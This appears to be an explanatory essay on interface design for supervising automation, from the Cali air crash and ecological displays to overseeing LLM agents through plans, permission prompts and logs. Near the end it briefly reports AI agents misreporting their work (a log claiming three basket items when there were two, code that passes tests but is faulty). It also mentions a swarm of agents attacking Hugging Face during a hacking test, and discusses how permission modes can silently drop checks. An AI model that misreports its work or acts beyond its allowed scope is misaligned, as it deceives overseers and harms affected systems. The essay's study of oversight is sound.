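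Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 757-223 N651AA, Wednesday 20 December 1995* reproduces the official contributing factors, which include the deleted points and the different names on the charts and in the computer. The investigators also criticised the crew for continuing the approach when they no longer knew where they were. A better entry screen might have prevented the wrong turn, but it would not have given the crew more time to prepare.

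### Making the result visible

A supervisor who believes that "R" means Rozo will see nothing wrong with the letter on the screen. The preview therefore has to show what the computer will do with the entry. At Cali, the dashed line showed the direction of the new route but not where it ended. If the map had zoomed out to include Bogotá and labelled the beacon "Romeo, Bogotá", the error would have been much easier for the pilots to notice.

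The preview should also show anything that could make the path dangerous. The 757's map showed the route but not the mountains. Aeronautica Civil thought this could cause pilots who relied on the map to lose track of nearby terrain, and it recommended adding terrain to such displays. According to the FAA's *Boeing 757-223*, the accident led to a requirement for terrain awareness and warning systems in transport aircraft. These systems work even if a pilot forgets to check a preview.

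Software can also compare the new path with the old one and flag a large departure. The coordinates in the accident report place Tulua about 31 nautical miles from Rozo and 132 from Romeo, with Romeo and Rozo about 151 apart. Flying from Tulua to Rozo by way of Romeo would therefore cover about 132 + 151 = 283 nautical miles instead of 31. A warning about any change that more than doubled the remaining distance would easily have caught this entry.

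Such a warning would also appear when a crew deliberately diverted to a distant airport, so a designer would have to choose the threshold with false alarms in mind. It probably would not have appeared for the turn back towards the runway, because that path was short and led to the right place, and only a check against the terrain would have shown the danger.

Consistent names would have helped earlier than any of these checks. Aeronautica Civil recommended that flight computers present information as much like the charts as possible, and that airlines tell pilots about every difference until then. Such training relies on pilots remembering one exception among many. A list that included Rozo and gave each beacon's city and distance would have shown the exception when the pilots needed to see it.

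### Making an entry easy to reverse

Operators can recover from many wrong entries if they can undo them quickly. Undoing an entry is simple before the vehicle has moved, because the computer only needs to restore the previous plan. Kaufmann and colleagues' competition software, for example, let the supervisor reset a completed task during the mission if a robot had to restart.

Undo is harder once the vehicle is moving. At Cali, the crew tried to correct the error by turning back, but after a minute of flying east, the direct route was no longer safe. An "undo" button that restored the old destination could have had the same result. The computer should instead work out a safe path from the vehicle's current position back to the old plan, and show it before the vehicle turns.

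The old plan also has to remain available. Aeronautica Civil recommended that flight computers keep displaying the points between the aircraft and its new destination after a "direct to" command. Boeing had already developed software that did this, but the airline had not installed it on the accident aircraft. On a drone operator's map, the cancelled route could stay visible as a faint line until the operator dismissed it. This would add some clutter, but the operator could see what had changed and would not have to remember the old route.

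### When to ask for confirmation

Some actions can't be undone, such as firing a weapon or dropping a drone's only life raft. Asking for confirmation gives the supervisor one more chance to notice an error, but it also delays every correct entry. Suppose one entry in 500 is wrong, each confirmation takes four seconds, and supervisors catch half the wrong entries this way. They would spend 500 × 4 × 2 = 4,000 seconds, or 67 minutes, on confirmations for every error they caught.

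That could be worthwhile if the error would destroy an aircraft, but not if it would make a drone arrive a minute late. If only one entry in 20 needed confirmation, and those entries included all the dangerous errors, the time spent per error caught would fall to 200 seconds. The calculation also depends on people continuing to read the question. They may stop if the right answer is nearly always "yes", and then the confirmation takes time without catching any errors.

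Evidence suggests that asking for approval does not guarantee a careful check. The crew at Cali skipped the check their airline required, and many operators in Cummings and colleagues' experiment ignored the scheduler's prompts. Both cases involved time pressure. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about confirmations, because the scheduler prompted operators to consider a better plan, not to confirm a risky one.

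People can do better when reviewing plans is their main job. *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?* (Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2017) reports a field trial in which human coordinators at a headquarters inspected a planning program's plans and corrected some of them. The coordinators and the program worked together successfully in most cases. None of these studies compared the same interface with and without a confirmation step, so they cannot show how many errors such a step prevents.

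The wording of the question probably matters as well. At Cali, "Fly direct to R?" would only have repeated what the pilots believed, while "Fly to Romeo, Bogotá, 132 miles east-northeast?" would have contradicted it. Naming the consequence also makes each question different, so people may be less likely to approve it by habit. AI agents create the same risk of habitual approval when they ask permission for every action.

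If the coastguard operator made a small change of altitude, the interface could apply it immediately and offer an undo button. If the operator ordered all five drones to a bay too far away for them to return, the interface could hold the order and display "None of the five drones will have enough battery to return. Send them anyway?"

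## Is it better to show the limits on all plans than to recommend one?

The warning about the five drones appears only after the operator has given an order that would strand them. An interface could instead shade the part of the map from which the drones could not get home, so the operator sees the limit while planning. The shading would help the operator judge any route, including one that no planning program had suggested, but it would not tell them where to search.

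In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) proposed showing operators the limits on all plans in complex systems such as nuclear power plants. They called the approach ecological because the designer starts from the environment in which people work. The display shows how the physical laws, equipment and rules of that environment limit any plan.

Vicente and Rasmussen were mainly concerned with events that nobody had planned for. Operators have practice with routine events, and procedures or automatic recommendations can help with rare events that designers foresaw. When an event is unforeseen, operators have to work out a response themselves. Vicente and Rasmussen cite a 1969 review of 29 serious nuclear incidents and 100 air transport accidents, which traced the errors to unfamiliar situations that designers had not foreseen or could not have foreseen.

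### How designers find the limits

When a system is working normally, certain relationships hold between its quantities. For example, a drone flying one kilometre in still air uses a predictable amount of battery. Vicente and Rasmussen treat a fault as a break in one of these relationships. Operators can recognise the break only if the interface shows every quantity involved. Nobody knows beforehand which relationship will break, so the interface should show all those that matter to the system's goals.

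The designer finds these limits by drawing up an abstraction hierarchy, which describes the system at several levels, from its purpose down to its physical layout. Vicente and Rasmussen use five levels for process plants. The table shows these levels for the coastguard operator's search.

| Level | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Find the boat before dark and bring every drone home |
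| Abstract function | Flows and balances that the system must obey | Energy left in the battery against energy needed to return |
| Generalised function | The basic jobs the system does | Flying, searching, sending pictures |
| Physical function | What each component can do | Motor power, battery capacity, radio range |
| Physical form | Where things are and what they look like | The drone is 2 km east of the wind farm |

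Moving up a level shows why something matters, and moving down shows how the system achieves it. The radio has to work so that the drone can send pictures, and the operator needs the pictures to find the boat.

Suppose ice forms on a drone's propellers, a problem its designers didn't anticipate. The drone normally uses 1% of its battery per kilometre, but now it uses 1.5%. With 45% left above the reserve, it can fly 30 km instead of 45. The battery reading and the distance flown each look normal on their own. If the display plots one against the other, next to a line for normal use, the operator can see that the drone is using too much energy. They can call the drone back before they know the cause, then check the motors and propellers.

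### Skills, rules and knowledge

Rasmussen distinguished three ways in which people control a system. Skill-based behaviour is smooth, practised action that needs little conscious thought, such as dragging a route around an obstacle. Rule-based behaviour is a learned response to a familiar sign, such as sending the drone home when the battery symbol turns yellow. Knowledge-based behaviour is reasoning about how the system works, such as trying to explain why the drone is using so much energy.

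Reasoning is the only one of the three that can handle something completely new, but it is slow and can go badly wrong. Vicente and Rasmussen describe an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik in which people judged size either by eye or by arithmetic. More people got the exact answer by arithmetic, but their answers varied more than ten times as widely as those of people judging by eye, who were seldom exactly right but nearly always close.

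Rules fail when a sign stops meaning what it usually means. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators used the water level in one tank, the pressurizer, to judge how much water was in the reactor's cooling system. This normally worked, but once the cooling water began to boil, the level no longer showed how much water there was. The operators went on using it. Vicente and Rasmussen argue that the interface should have shown them directly that the system had reached boiling conditions.

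They therefore recommend letting operators act directly on objects on the screen, matching each visual sign consistently to a real limit, and showing the whole abstraction hierarchy. Operators can then notice many problems by eye and still have the information to reason about the rest.

### How a solution-space display works

Air traffic controllers must keep aircraft at similar heights at least 5 nautical miles apart. *Ecological interface design* (Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues, 2017) describes a display called the solution space diagram, which shows the headings and speeds that would break this rule. The diagram is a ring around the aircraft the controller has selected. Direction from the centre represents heading, and distance represents speed. The ring's inner and outer edges mark the aircraft's minimum and maximum speeds.

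In a hypothetical example, aircraft A is flying north at 400 knots. Aircraft B is 20 nautical miles to the north-east and is flying west at the same speed. If we treat B as standing still, A moves at its relative velocity, which is its own velocity minus B's. That velocity points straight at B, so the aircraft will collide in about two minutes.

To keep the required distance, A's relative path must stay outside a circle around B with a radius of 5 nautical miles. A line from A that just touches this circle makes an angle with the line between the aircraft of

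arcsin(5/20) = 14.5°.

Any relative heading within 14.5° on either side of the line between the aircraft therefore leads to a conflict, and these headings form a wedge. But the controller chooses A's actual velocity, not its relative velocity, so the computer adds B's velocity to every point in the wedge. This moves the wedge without changing its shape, and the display shades the part inside the ring.

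Because the two aircraft fly at the same speed, turning A changes the direction of its motion relative to B by half the angle of the turn. A therefore has to turn at least 29° to leave the shaded area. A right turn takes it behind B and a left turn takes it in front. Without turning, A would have to slow to below about 236 knots or speed up to above about 678. If A can fly only between 350 and 450 knots, the controller will see that the shading covers the full width of the ring at the present heading, so changing speed alone won't work.

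The wedge gets wider as the aircraft approach each other.

| Distance between A and B | Time to collision | Half-width of the wedge | Smallest turn that avoids a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 nautical miles | 4 min 15 s | 7.2° | 14° |
| 20 nautical miles | 2 min 7 s | 14.5° | 29° |
| 10 nautical miles | 1 min 4 s | 30° | 60° |

Every other nearby aircraft adds its own wedge to the diagram. If a third aircraft blocked right turns of between 20° and 50°, a computer that had not accounted for it might recommend a 30° right turn. The controller could see from the diagram that this turn would replace one conflict with another. A left turn of 29° or a right turn of just over 50° would be clear, and the controller could choose between them.

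### Do these displays help with unforeseen events?

Vicente and Rasmussen report an early test of two displays for DURESS, a simulation of water and heat flowing through two reservoirs. One display showed only the settings of the components and the values the operator had to control. The other also showed higher-level information from the abstraction hierarchy. People watched the simulation for 25 to 30 seconds, then recalled its final state and said whether anything was wrong. They had no training in diagnosing faults and did not know which faults to expect.

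The fuller display helped people diagnose the process better, but mainly those who already understood the theory behind the process. Accurate diagnosis was also associated with accurate memory of the higher-level values, but not of the component settings. Vicente and Rasmussen's summary gives no error rates, so it does not show how large the benefit was.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair because the rival display contained less information. Choosing the right information is arguably a major part of the method, so the experiment still supports showing the extra values. It does not necessarily support drawing them in a special way, because an ordinary screen with the same values added might have done as well.

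Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) ran a tougher test on a simulated boiling-water reactor, reported in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*. They recruited six licensed crews from the plant the simulator was based on. They compared three displays: an ecological display, a computerised copy of the plant's original wall panels, and an improved version of that copy with small trend graphs and other graphics added by experts. The new displays covered only the turbine side of the plant, so the researchers analysed only the turbine operators' performance.

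Each crew worked through six scenarios, two with each display. The plant's procedures covered the fault in half of the scenarios. An expert gave operators points for actions on a list prepared in advance, scoring the 5 to 10 minutes before the first alarm separately from the 30 to 40 minutes after it.

| | Before the first alarm | After the first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fault covered by procedures | Negligible difference | Negligible difference |
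| Fault not covered by procedures | Ecological display better | Negligible difference |

This pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.02) and accounted for 12% of the variation in scores after adjustment for workload. It only partly fits the theory that ecological displays help most with unforeseen events, because Lau and colleagues had expected the advantage to continue after the alarm. They suggest that operators may have spent some of the later phase carrying out solutions they had already planned, and so done proportionally less problem-solving. All three displays also had the same controls, which may have led operators to act similarly.

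The result is encouraging because the operators were professionals and one of the rival displays was good. But each crew faced only one unforeseen fault with each display, so the key comparison depends on only six runs per display. The scores also combined omissions, wrong actions, response times and strategy, so they can't show how many errors the ecological display prevented.

### Routine work and known faults

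Anokhin and Ivkin, in *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Supporting Cognitive Activity*, found larger benefits with faults the designers knew about. Six licensed operators at the Leningrad nuclear plant's simulator had to keep the water level steady in the vessels that separate steam from water. On the new display, one bar showed how much steam was leaving and another showed the total flow of water. A line joining the ends of the two bars was vertical when the flows balanced, so an operator could see an imbalance without calculating it.

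The operators finished sooner with this display in 80% of 42 runs and made their first response sooner in 92%. Anokhin and Ivkin also report that errors were four times less frequent. However, operators did the four exercises with the conventional panels first and then repeated them with the new display, so practice may explain much of the gain. The new display also forecast the water level for the next three minutes, which is useful but separate from showing limits. The display's advantage was less clear in three realistic scenarios based on past incidents.

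Operators sometimes acted late or too sharply, so Anokhin and Ivkin concluded that the display needed an additional pointer to guide control actions. A display of limits may therefore not be enough on its own when an operator has only a minute to act.

None of these experiments compared a group shown limits with a group given a recommendation for the same task. They show that ecological displays can be better than conventional ones, but not whether limits are better than recommendations. The flight-planning experiments suggest that fewer pilots would adopt a bad plan if they had to choose their own, but pilots also lost time and fuel when they worked without suggestions.

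### Using the limits to check a recommendation

An interface can show the limits on all plans and also recommend one. Borst and Bijsterbosch's team asked 16 people to supervise an automated system that gave advice on avoiding conflicts, using the solution space diagram to help judge the advice. The researchers tested whether people could recognise advice based on faulty data, and what effect it had to show more explicitly which aircraft caused each shaded wedge, for example through mouse clicks.

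The explicit links significantly improved the detection and diagnosis of faults in a complex traffic scenario. But they also seemed to make people more likely to take over from the automation, whether or not there was a fault. This could lead to disuse of the automation, since people who can easily find their own solution may reject a good one it suggests. In the transparency experiments, by contrast, more information made people more likely to agree with the computer.

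The difference may be because an explanation of one plan draws attention to that plan, while a solution space also shows the alternatives. But the tasks differed in many other ways, and both versions of the air traffic display included the solution space, so this experiment cannot confirm that this is the cause.

### When the picture is wrong

The accuracy of a display of limits depends on its data. In Borst and Bijsterbosch's study, the aircraft symbols came from radar, but the shaded wedges came from positions that the aircraft broadcast themselves. Field studies have found differences of up to 7.5 nautical miles between the two sources, partly because of delayed or missed messages.

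An error that large could hide the collision in the worked example. If B's reported position lagged 7.5 nautical miles behind its real one, the computer would shade right turns of about 1° to 46°. A's present heading, which leads to a collision, would lie just outside the shaded area. The radar symbol would still be in the right place, so the wedge would point about 12° too far to the right. A controller could notice the mismatch by comparing the wedge with the symbol, but Borst and colleagues calculate that it would be too small to see at distances above 50 nautical miles.

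Earlier studies suggest that ecological displays can help people find such faults. As Borst and colleagues report, Reising and Sanderson compared displays of an industrial process and found that people diagnosed failures best with an ecological display that had a full set of sensors. Burns found that people detected faults fastest when related information was loosely integrated, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately when it was closely integrated. Designers should therefore keep the raw data visible beside the limits, preferably from an independent source.

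A missing limit is harder to spot than a misplaced one. Vicente and Rasmussen describe a study in which people estimated the chances of various failures from a diagram. When the researchers left out some causes, people tended to ignore them, as did technical experts. In a similar study of management decisions, people with an incomplete diagram did worse than people with no diagram.

Showing limits can be as brittle as recommending a plan if the designers leave out the same facts. The solution space diagram, for instance, shows other aircraft but not thunderstorms, so a controller might send an aircraft into a storm because that part of the diagram looks clear. An interface could reduce this risk by listing the hazards it accounts for.

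### Working close to the limit

People may also treat the edge of the shading as a target. In the worked example, a 29° turn keeps the aircraft exactly 5 nautical miles apart, leaving no margin for a gust of wind or a slow response. The controller has to judge how much margin to add.

A designer could draw a margin in a lighter shade. Keeping 7 nautical miles instead of 5 would widen the wedge to arcsin(7/20) = 20.5° on each side, so the smallest turn would be 41°. Controllers could still enter the lighter area in an emergency, but they would know that they were giving up the margin. Larger margins lengthen detours and might leave no clear area on a crowded screen. The results described here don't include how close people went to the limits, so this concern remains open.

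### How much training people need

Displays of this kind look unfamiliar, and *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (2014) acknowledges that work on them has raised several usability concerns. People who know the system can learn to read them fairly quickly. The reactor crews in Lau and colleagues' experiment had about seven hours of training, and the Leningrad operators recognised about three-quarters of the elements on their new display from a still picture, without explanation.

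Understanding the system itself is harder. Borst, Visser and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces*, taught 16 novices to avoid conflicts between aircraft. All learned standard strategies, such as sending a slow aircraft behind a faster one, and half also trained with the solution space diagram. After the researchers took the diagram away, the two groups performed about equally well, although those who had trained with it reasoned more about the situation and its wider goals. *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control*, an earlier paper on this training method, noted that such reflection delayed people's actions but occasionally helped them solve new kinds of conflict.

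Operators can also come to rely on a display without understanding what it shows. In six-month studies of process control, some students who used an ecological display did not think about what it showed and learned little about the process. A controller could likewise learn only to move an aircraft out of the shading, without understanding why passing behind another aircraft is often better than passing in front. Training should therefore include practice without the display, especially if it might fail during real work.

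### What a drone supervisor would need

The reactor and air traffic experiments did not involve drones, and fleets bring another problem. Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018) point out in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* that people who control vehicles have to think over several timescales at once. A pilot avoiding a mountain needs to know how steeply the aircraft can climb in the next few seconds, while one planning the rest of the flight needs to know which waypoints the aircraft can reach on time. They built separate displays for these two tasks and wrote that designers had not yet combined such timescales in one interface.

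The coastguard operator has the same difficulty with obstacles ahead, fog over the next bay and the battery needed to get home. Drawing every limit for five drones would cover the map in shading. Hoff and Hauser (2008), in *Applying a Cognitive Engineering Approach to Interface Design of Energy Management Systems*, suggest a way to layer such information for power grids. Their overview is a circle with nine segments, one for each aspect of the grid's condition. A segment turns red when something in it is outside its limits, and the operator can then open more detailed displays. Hoff and Hauser had not tested whether this design improved performance.

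A drone interface could use similar layers, with a small symbol for each drone's tightest limit and full shading only for the selected drone. If the computer recommended a route, the interface could draw it over the shading. The operator would not have to search for a route from scratch and could see how close the recommended route came to the edge of the drone's range and whether a safer one was available.

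## Do the same principles hold for AI agents that plan in language?

The coastguard operator can see on a map whether a route runs through a wind farm, but much of the work people now give to AI agents has no such map. These agents use a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to plan a series of steps and carry them out with other software, for example by searching websites, editing files or sending emails. Their supervisors follow the work mostly by reading.

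An operator might ask an agent to find out which fishing boats left harbour yesterday and have not returned, and to email their owners. The agent proposes to search the harbour register, list the missing boats and email the owners. The plan reads well, but the operator can't tell from it whether the register is up to date.

### How people supervise an agent

Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, has most of the usual controls. According to *Magentic-UI* (2025), the system first writes a plan as a list of steps, each with a title, details and the specialised agent that will carry it out. The user can edit the steps, ask for a new plan or accept it. A coordinating agent then assigns the steps one at a time and asks for approval again if the plan has to change. The user can watch the agent's web browser, take it over or pause the run. A log records each action, and a summary appears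 at the end.

Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found four kinds of oversight among software developers who use agents: control in advance, planning together with the agent, live monitoring and later review. Sheridan and Hennessy described much the same job for supervisors of other automated systems. A supervisor can check a route against the obstacles on a map, but a written plan is harder to judge because it may omit the fact that makes it wrong.

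An agent's actions are also more varied than a drone's. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers cannot list all of an agent's possible action sequences and failures, because they build agents to work flexibly in many settings. An ecological display, which shows the limits on all plans, would therefore be hard to build for an agent.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that a coding agent may open files or install software without leaving a trace in the finished code, so a developer who reads only that code may never find out. The agent's permission settings, which work much like autopilot modes, determine whether it asks first.

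### Does editing the plan improve the result?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan editing with 248 people recruited online. An assistant handled six simulated errands, such as booking a flight. It used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model much weaker than current ones. Its plans were right for three errands and flawed for the other three. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both and some could do neither.

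| What people could do | All six errands done correctly | Currency exchange (flawed plan) | Alarm (right plan) | Trip (right plan, often badly carried out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 54% | 0% | 95% | 6% |
| Approve or correct actions | 53% | 0% | 89% | 23% |
| Edit the plan | 47% | 10% | 75% | 3% |
| Both | 56% | 13% | 82% | 22% |

Neither kind of involvement significantly changed the overall success rate. Editing helped with the currency exchange, where the plan combined two transactions in one step. The assistant turned each step into a single action, so it left out one transaction unless someone split the step. But on the alarm errand, the plan was already correct, and people who could edit it did significantly worse. Across all errands, editing slightly lowered the average quality of the plans.

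Approving each action helped with the trip because the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Even so, more than three-quarters of the people who could correct the itinerary ended up with the wrong result. Both kinds of involvement also increased workload.

The researchers asked all participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. In the two groups that could not edit, an average of 87% of people trusted each flawed plan and 87% trusted each correct one, which gives a sensitivity of zero in the formula used earlier.

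This makes people look slightly worse than they were. One of the flawed plans led to the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened, so trusting it was often reasonable. The flawed plans were also all for errands that people in a pilot study had considered riskier, so the two sets of plans differed in more than quality. The clearest failure was the currency exchange, where at least 80% of people in these two groups trusted the plan, but it never produced the right result for either group.

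The flaw in that plan was also specific to the software. Participants could recognise it only if they remembered from the tutorial that each step allowed one action. People might do better with flaws they could spot using ordinary knowledge, such as an out-of-date harbour register.

Everyone in the experiment started from the assistant's plan, so it cannot show whether people would judge an agent's plan better if they wrote their own first. Designers of such agents therefore have only an analogy with flight planning to guide the timing of suggestions, and planning first was an unreliable safeguard even in the military experiment.

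Approving a plan beforehand also can't cover choices that arise only while the agent is working. In the boat example, the operator could not know that two boats shared a name until the agent opened the register. The agent then has to ask, or guess and record its guess somewhere the operator will see it.

### How carefully do people answer permission prompts?

Magentic-UI is designed to ask the user for confirmation only when an action may be hard to undo. Its developers sort actions into three groups: those that always need confirmation, such as uploading a file; those that never do, such as scrolling a page; and those that sometimes do, such as clicking a button, which might be harmless or might buy something. For the third group, a second language model decides whether to ask. This resembles the earlier idea of asking for confirmation only where an error would be dangerous, but it depends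 on the second model recognising the dangerous clicks.

Many other agents ask much more often and explain less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial products show one raw command on a single line. A user may see a routine-looking command such as "python3 setup.py". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that approving this command lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Like the letter "R" at Cali, the prompt repeats the instruction without showing its result.

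That study examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files; some cases involved both. People choose which problems to report, so these counts do not show how often either occurs.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans they see, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic reported these figures itself and used them to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check.

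People who approve 97% of commands are not necessarily careless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. The higher rejection rate for plans is also hard to interpret, because users may reject a sound plan simply because they changed their minds. To measure errors, researchers need commands they know are dangerous.

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which the software would not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. About 17% of those who saw it early in the session rejected it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

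If the testers approved safe commands as often as Claude Code's users approve prompts in general, their sensitivity would be 1.88 − 1.10 = 0.78, with a strong bias towards approving (c = −1.49). The students who chose between two vehicles had a sensitivity of 1.81 even with the less transparent display. The tasks were very different. One difference is that each student had only one decision to make at a time, while the testers had to interrupt their coding for every prompt.

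This is the most direct evidence that information load leads to errors when people supervise agents, but it comes from a company with an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command. Anthropic does not say how it chose when the dangerous command would appear, and people whose sessions contained more prompts may have differed in other ways. Anthropic also does not report how many safe commands the automated check blocked in the test, so we cannot calculate the check's sensitivity.

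Anthropic's analysis of real sessions has similar limits, because users chose their own settings and an AI model graded the harm. Among sessions that the company's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check.

A smaller study of 16 people, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), found similar habits. Only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. The habit is probably not limited to Anthropic's testers, although these findings are self-reported.

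*From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have switched from checking each command to watching the work as a whole for signs of trouble. Interruptions alone don't show whether they stopped the agent at the right moments.

### Permissions as modes

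Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a default mode in which Claude Code prompts the user for approval before it runs commands or changes files. Users could avoid the prompts with a sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools from the rest of the computer, or with a setting that turns off all permission checks. In the newer auto mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as risky.

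Like an autopilot's modes, auto mode can end without a command from the user. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

Stored permissions are easier to overlook. A user can create a rule that lets the agent run any Python command without asking. According to Anthropic, auto mode suspends such broad rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

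| Event | What the agent does with a Python command | What the user may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| User creates the rule in manual mode | Runs it without asking | The rule saves time |
| User switches to auto mode | Sends it to the automated check | The agent now has more freedom |
| User returns to manual mode before a risky job | Runs it without asking | The agent will ask about everything |

In the last row, the user has switched to a mode that looks more careful, and doing so has removed the only check on these commands. Degani and Heymann would call this an error state. It may be fairly common, since by Anthropic's own count about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created some rule of this kind by June 2026.

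An interface could prevent this mistake by showing the effect next to the mode's name, as in "Manual: Python commands run without asking". It could also narrow stored permissions, so that they do less harm when the user forgets about them. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system in which "Always Allow" applied only within a specific boundary, while the ordinary version gave unrestricted use of the whole tool.

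None of the studies described here tested whether people knew which permission mode was active, or whether mistaking the mode led to errors. The case for mode awareness with AI agents therefore depends on the analogy with aircraft and on the logic of the formal check.

### Do logs help people find wrong steps?

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use Magentic-UI's logs. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

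In the opening study, participants gave Magentic-UI several jobs at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed. Another participant ordered pizza and side dishes. The agent wrote in its log that it had put three items in the basket, and the participant believed this without looking at the basket, which contained two.

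Participants also found the logs long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three kinds of summary on finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. A short text linked each claim to a screenshot. A checklist showed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that the family would bring no guests.

People recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. The participants' explanations are more informative, because when they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show a sensible series of steps without showing that the agent carried one of them out badly.

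The final study compared the ordinary log with a new display that combined the log, the checklist and highlighted evidence. Each participant judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the log (35 of 48 judgements) and 77% with the new display (37 of 48).

The published averages for each kind of answer imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with both the ordinary log and the new display. The two extra right judgements with the new display came entirely from rejecting two fewer right answers. This is the same pattern as in the transparency experiments, though with far fewer judgements.

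With the new display, people took 230 seconds instead of 271 to find an error when they found one. They were also more confident in their mistake when they missed one, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the checklist's green ticks contributed to this confidence. The ticks followed the agent's reasoning, so the display showed a tick even if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement.

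Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Even so, the study suggests a risk in highlighting: it can draw people to the evidence the agent used, when the error may lie in something the agent never looked for. For the coastguard operator, "Register last updated: Friday" would be more useful than a tick beside "Checked the harbour register".

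### Why passing a test can be misleading

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how people miss plausible errors. They had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, and on another two it had a fault that made a built-in test fail, with a comment explaining the problem. On the remaining two, the code had a fault but passed the test. Participants knew that the test covered only basic functions.

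They fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden faults for which the researchers had results. The table shows how far their checks got.

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the built-in test | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more faults without going through all these stages. Of the 43 remaining faults, 23 were on tasks where people had made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code.

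One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the example again would not necessarily reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance would not be zero. To try this, a participant had to think of refunds as something that could go wrong, which takes more than being active or attentive.

People rated their confidence four or five out of five on 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the fault in place, so their confidence was almost no help in telling whether the code was right. Time was a better sign, since they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others. More experienced programmers fixed more faults, but people who had used AI agents more did not.

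A failed test is a very salient alert, and participants readily identified the faults it revealed. But its effect on later work may not last. When a task with a hidden fault came right after one with a failed test, people fixed 12 of 24 faults. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. That second comparison included only six people, so the drop could be much smaller in a larger study.

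A passed test is just as visible and can mislead. Dhanorkar found that developers sometimes treat test results as a guarantee that the code is correct. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that an interface should show what the tests did not cover and help users test it, though they did not evaluate such a display. A display reading "Passed: charges, cancellations. Not tested: refunds" would have pointed to the missing check.

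Showing people their mistakes may also help. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden faults they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They checked no more often, but they targeted their checks better. Practice probably explains some of the improvement, and some participants had realised that the tasks contained traps. Real users seldom get such prompt and complete feedback.

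These experiments are direct evidence that people respond to conspicuous signs of success and failure in an agent's work. Unlike the colour and movement experiments, they don't isolate salience, because the failed test also came with an explanation of the fault.

### How many agents could a person check?

In all these studies, one person reviewed one agent or a few. There was much more to review in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

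That is about ten messages a minute, roughly ten times the rate that counts as an alarm flood in a process plant. Unlike alarms, most of these messages need no response, but a person reading them live would have had about six seconds for each. Reading them afterwards at ten seconds each would take 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks.

The agents' own records were much longer. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, and many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. If each had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript. Reading all of them would take 65,000 hours, more than 30 years of full-time work.

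Three investigators had six days and gave most of the reading to other AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing, and checked samples of the results. METR reports that these agents were often unreliable. One left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, so the summaries were too long to check fully.

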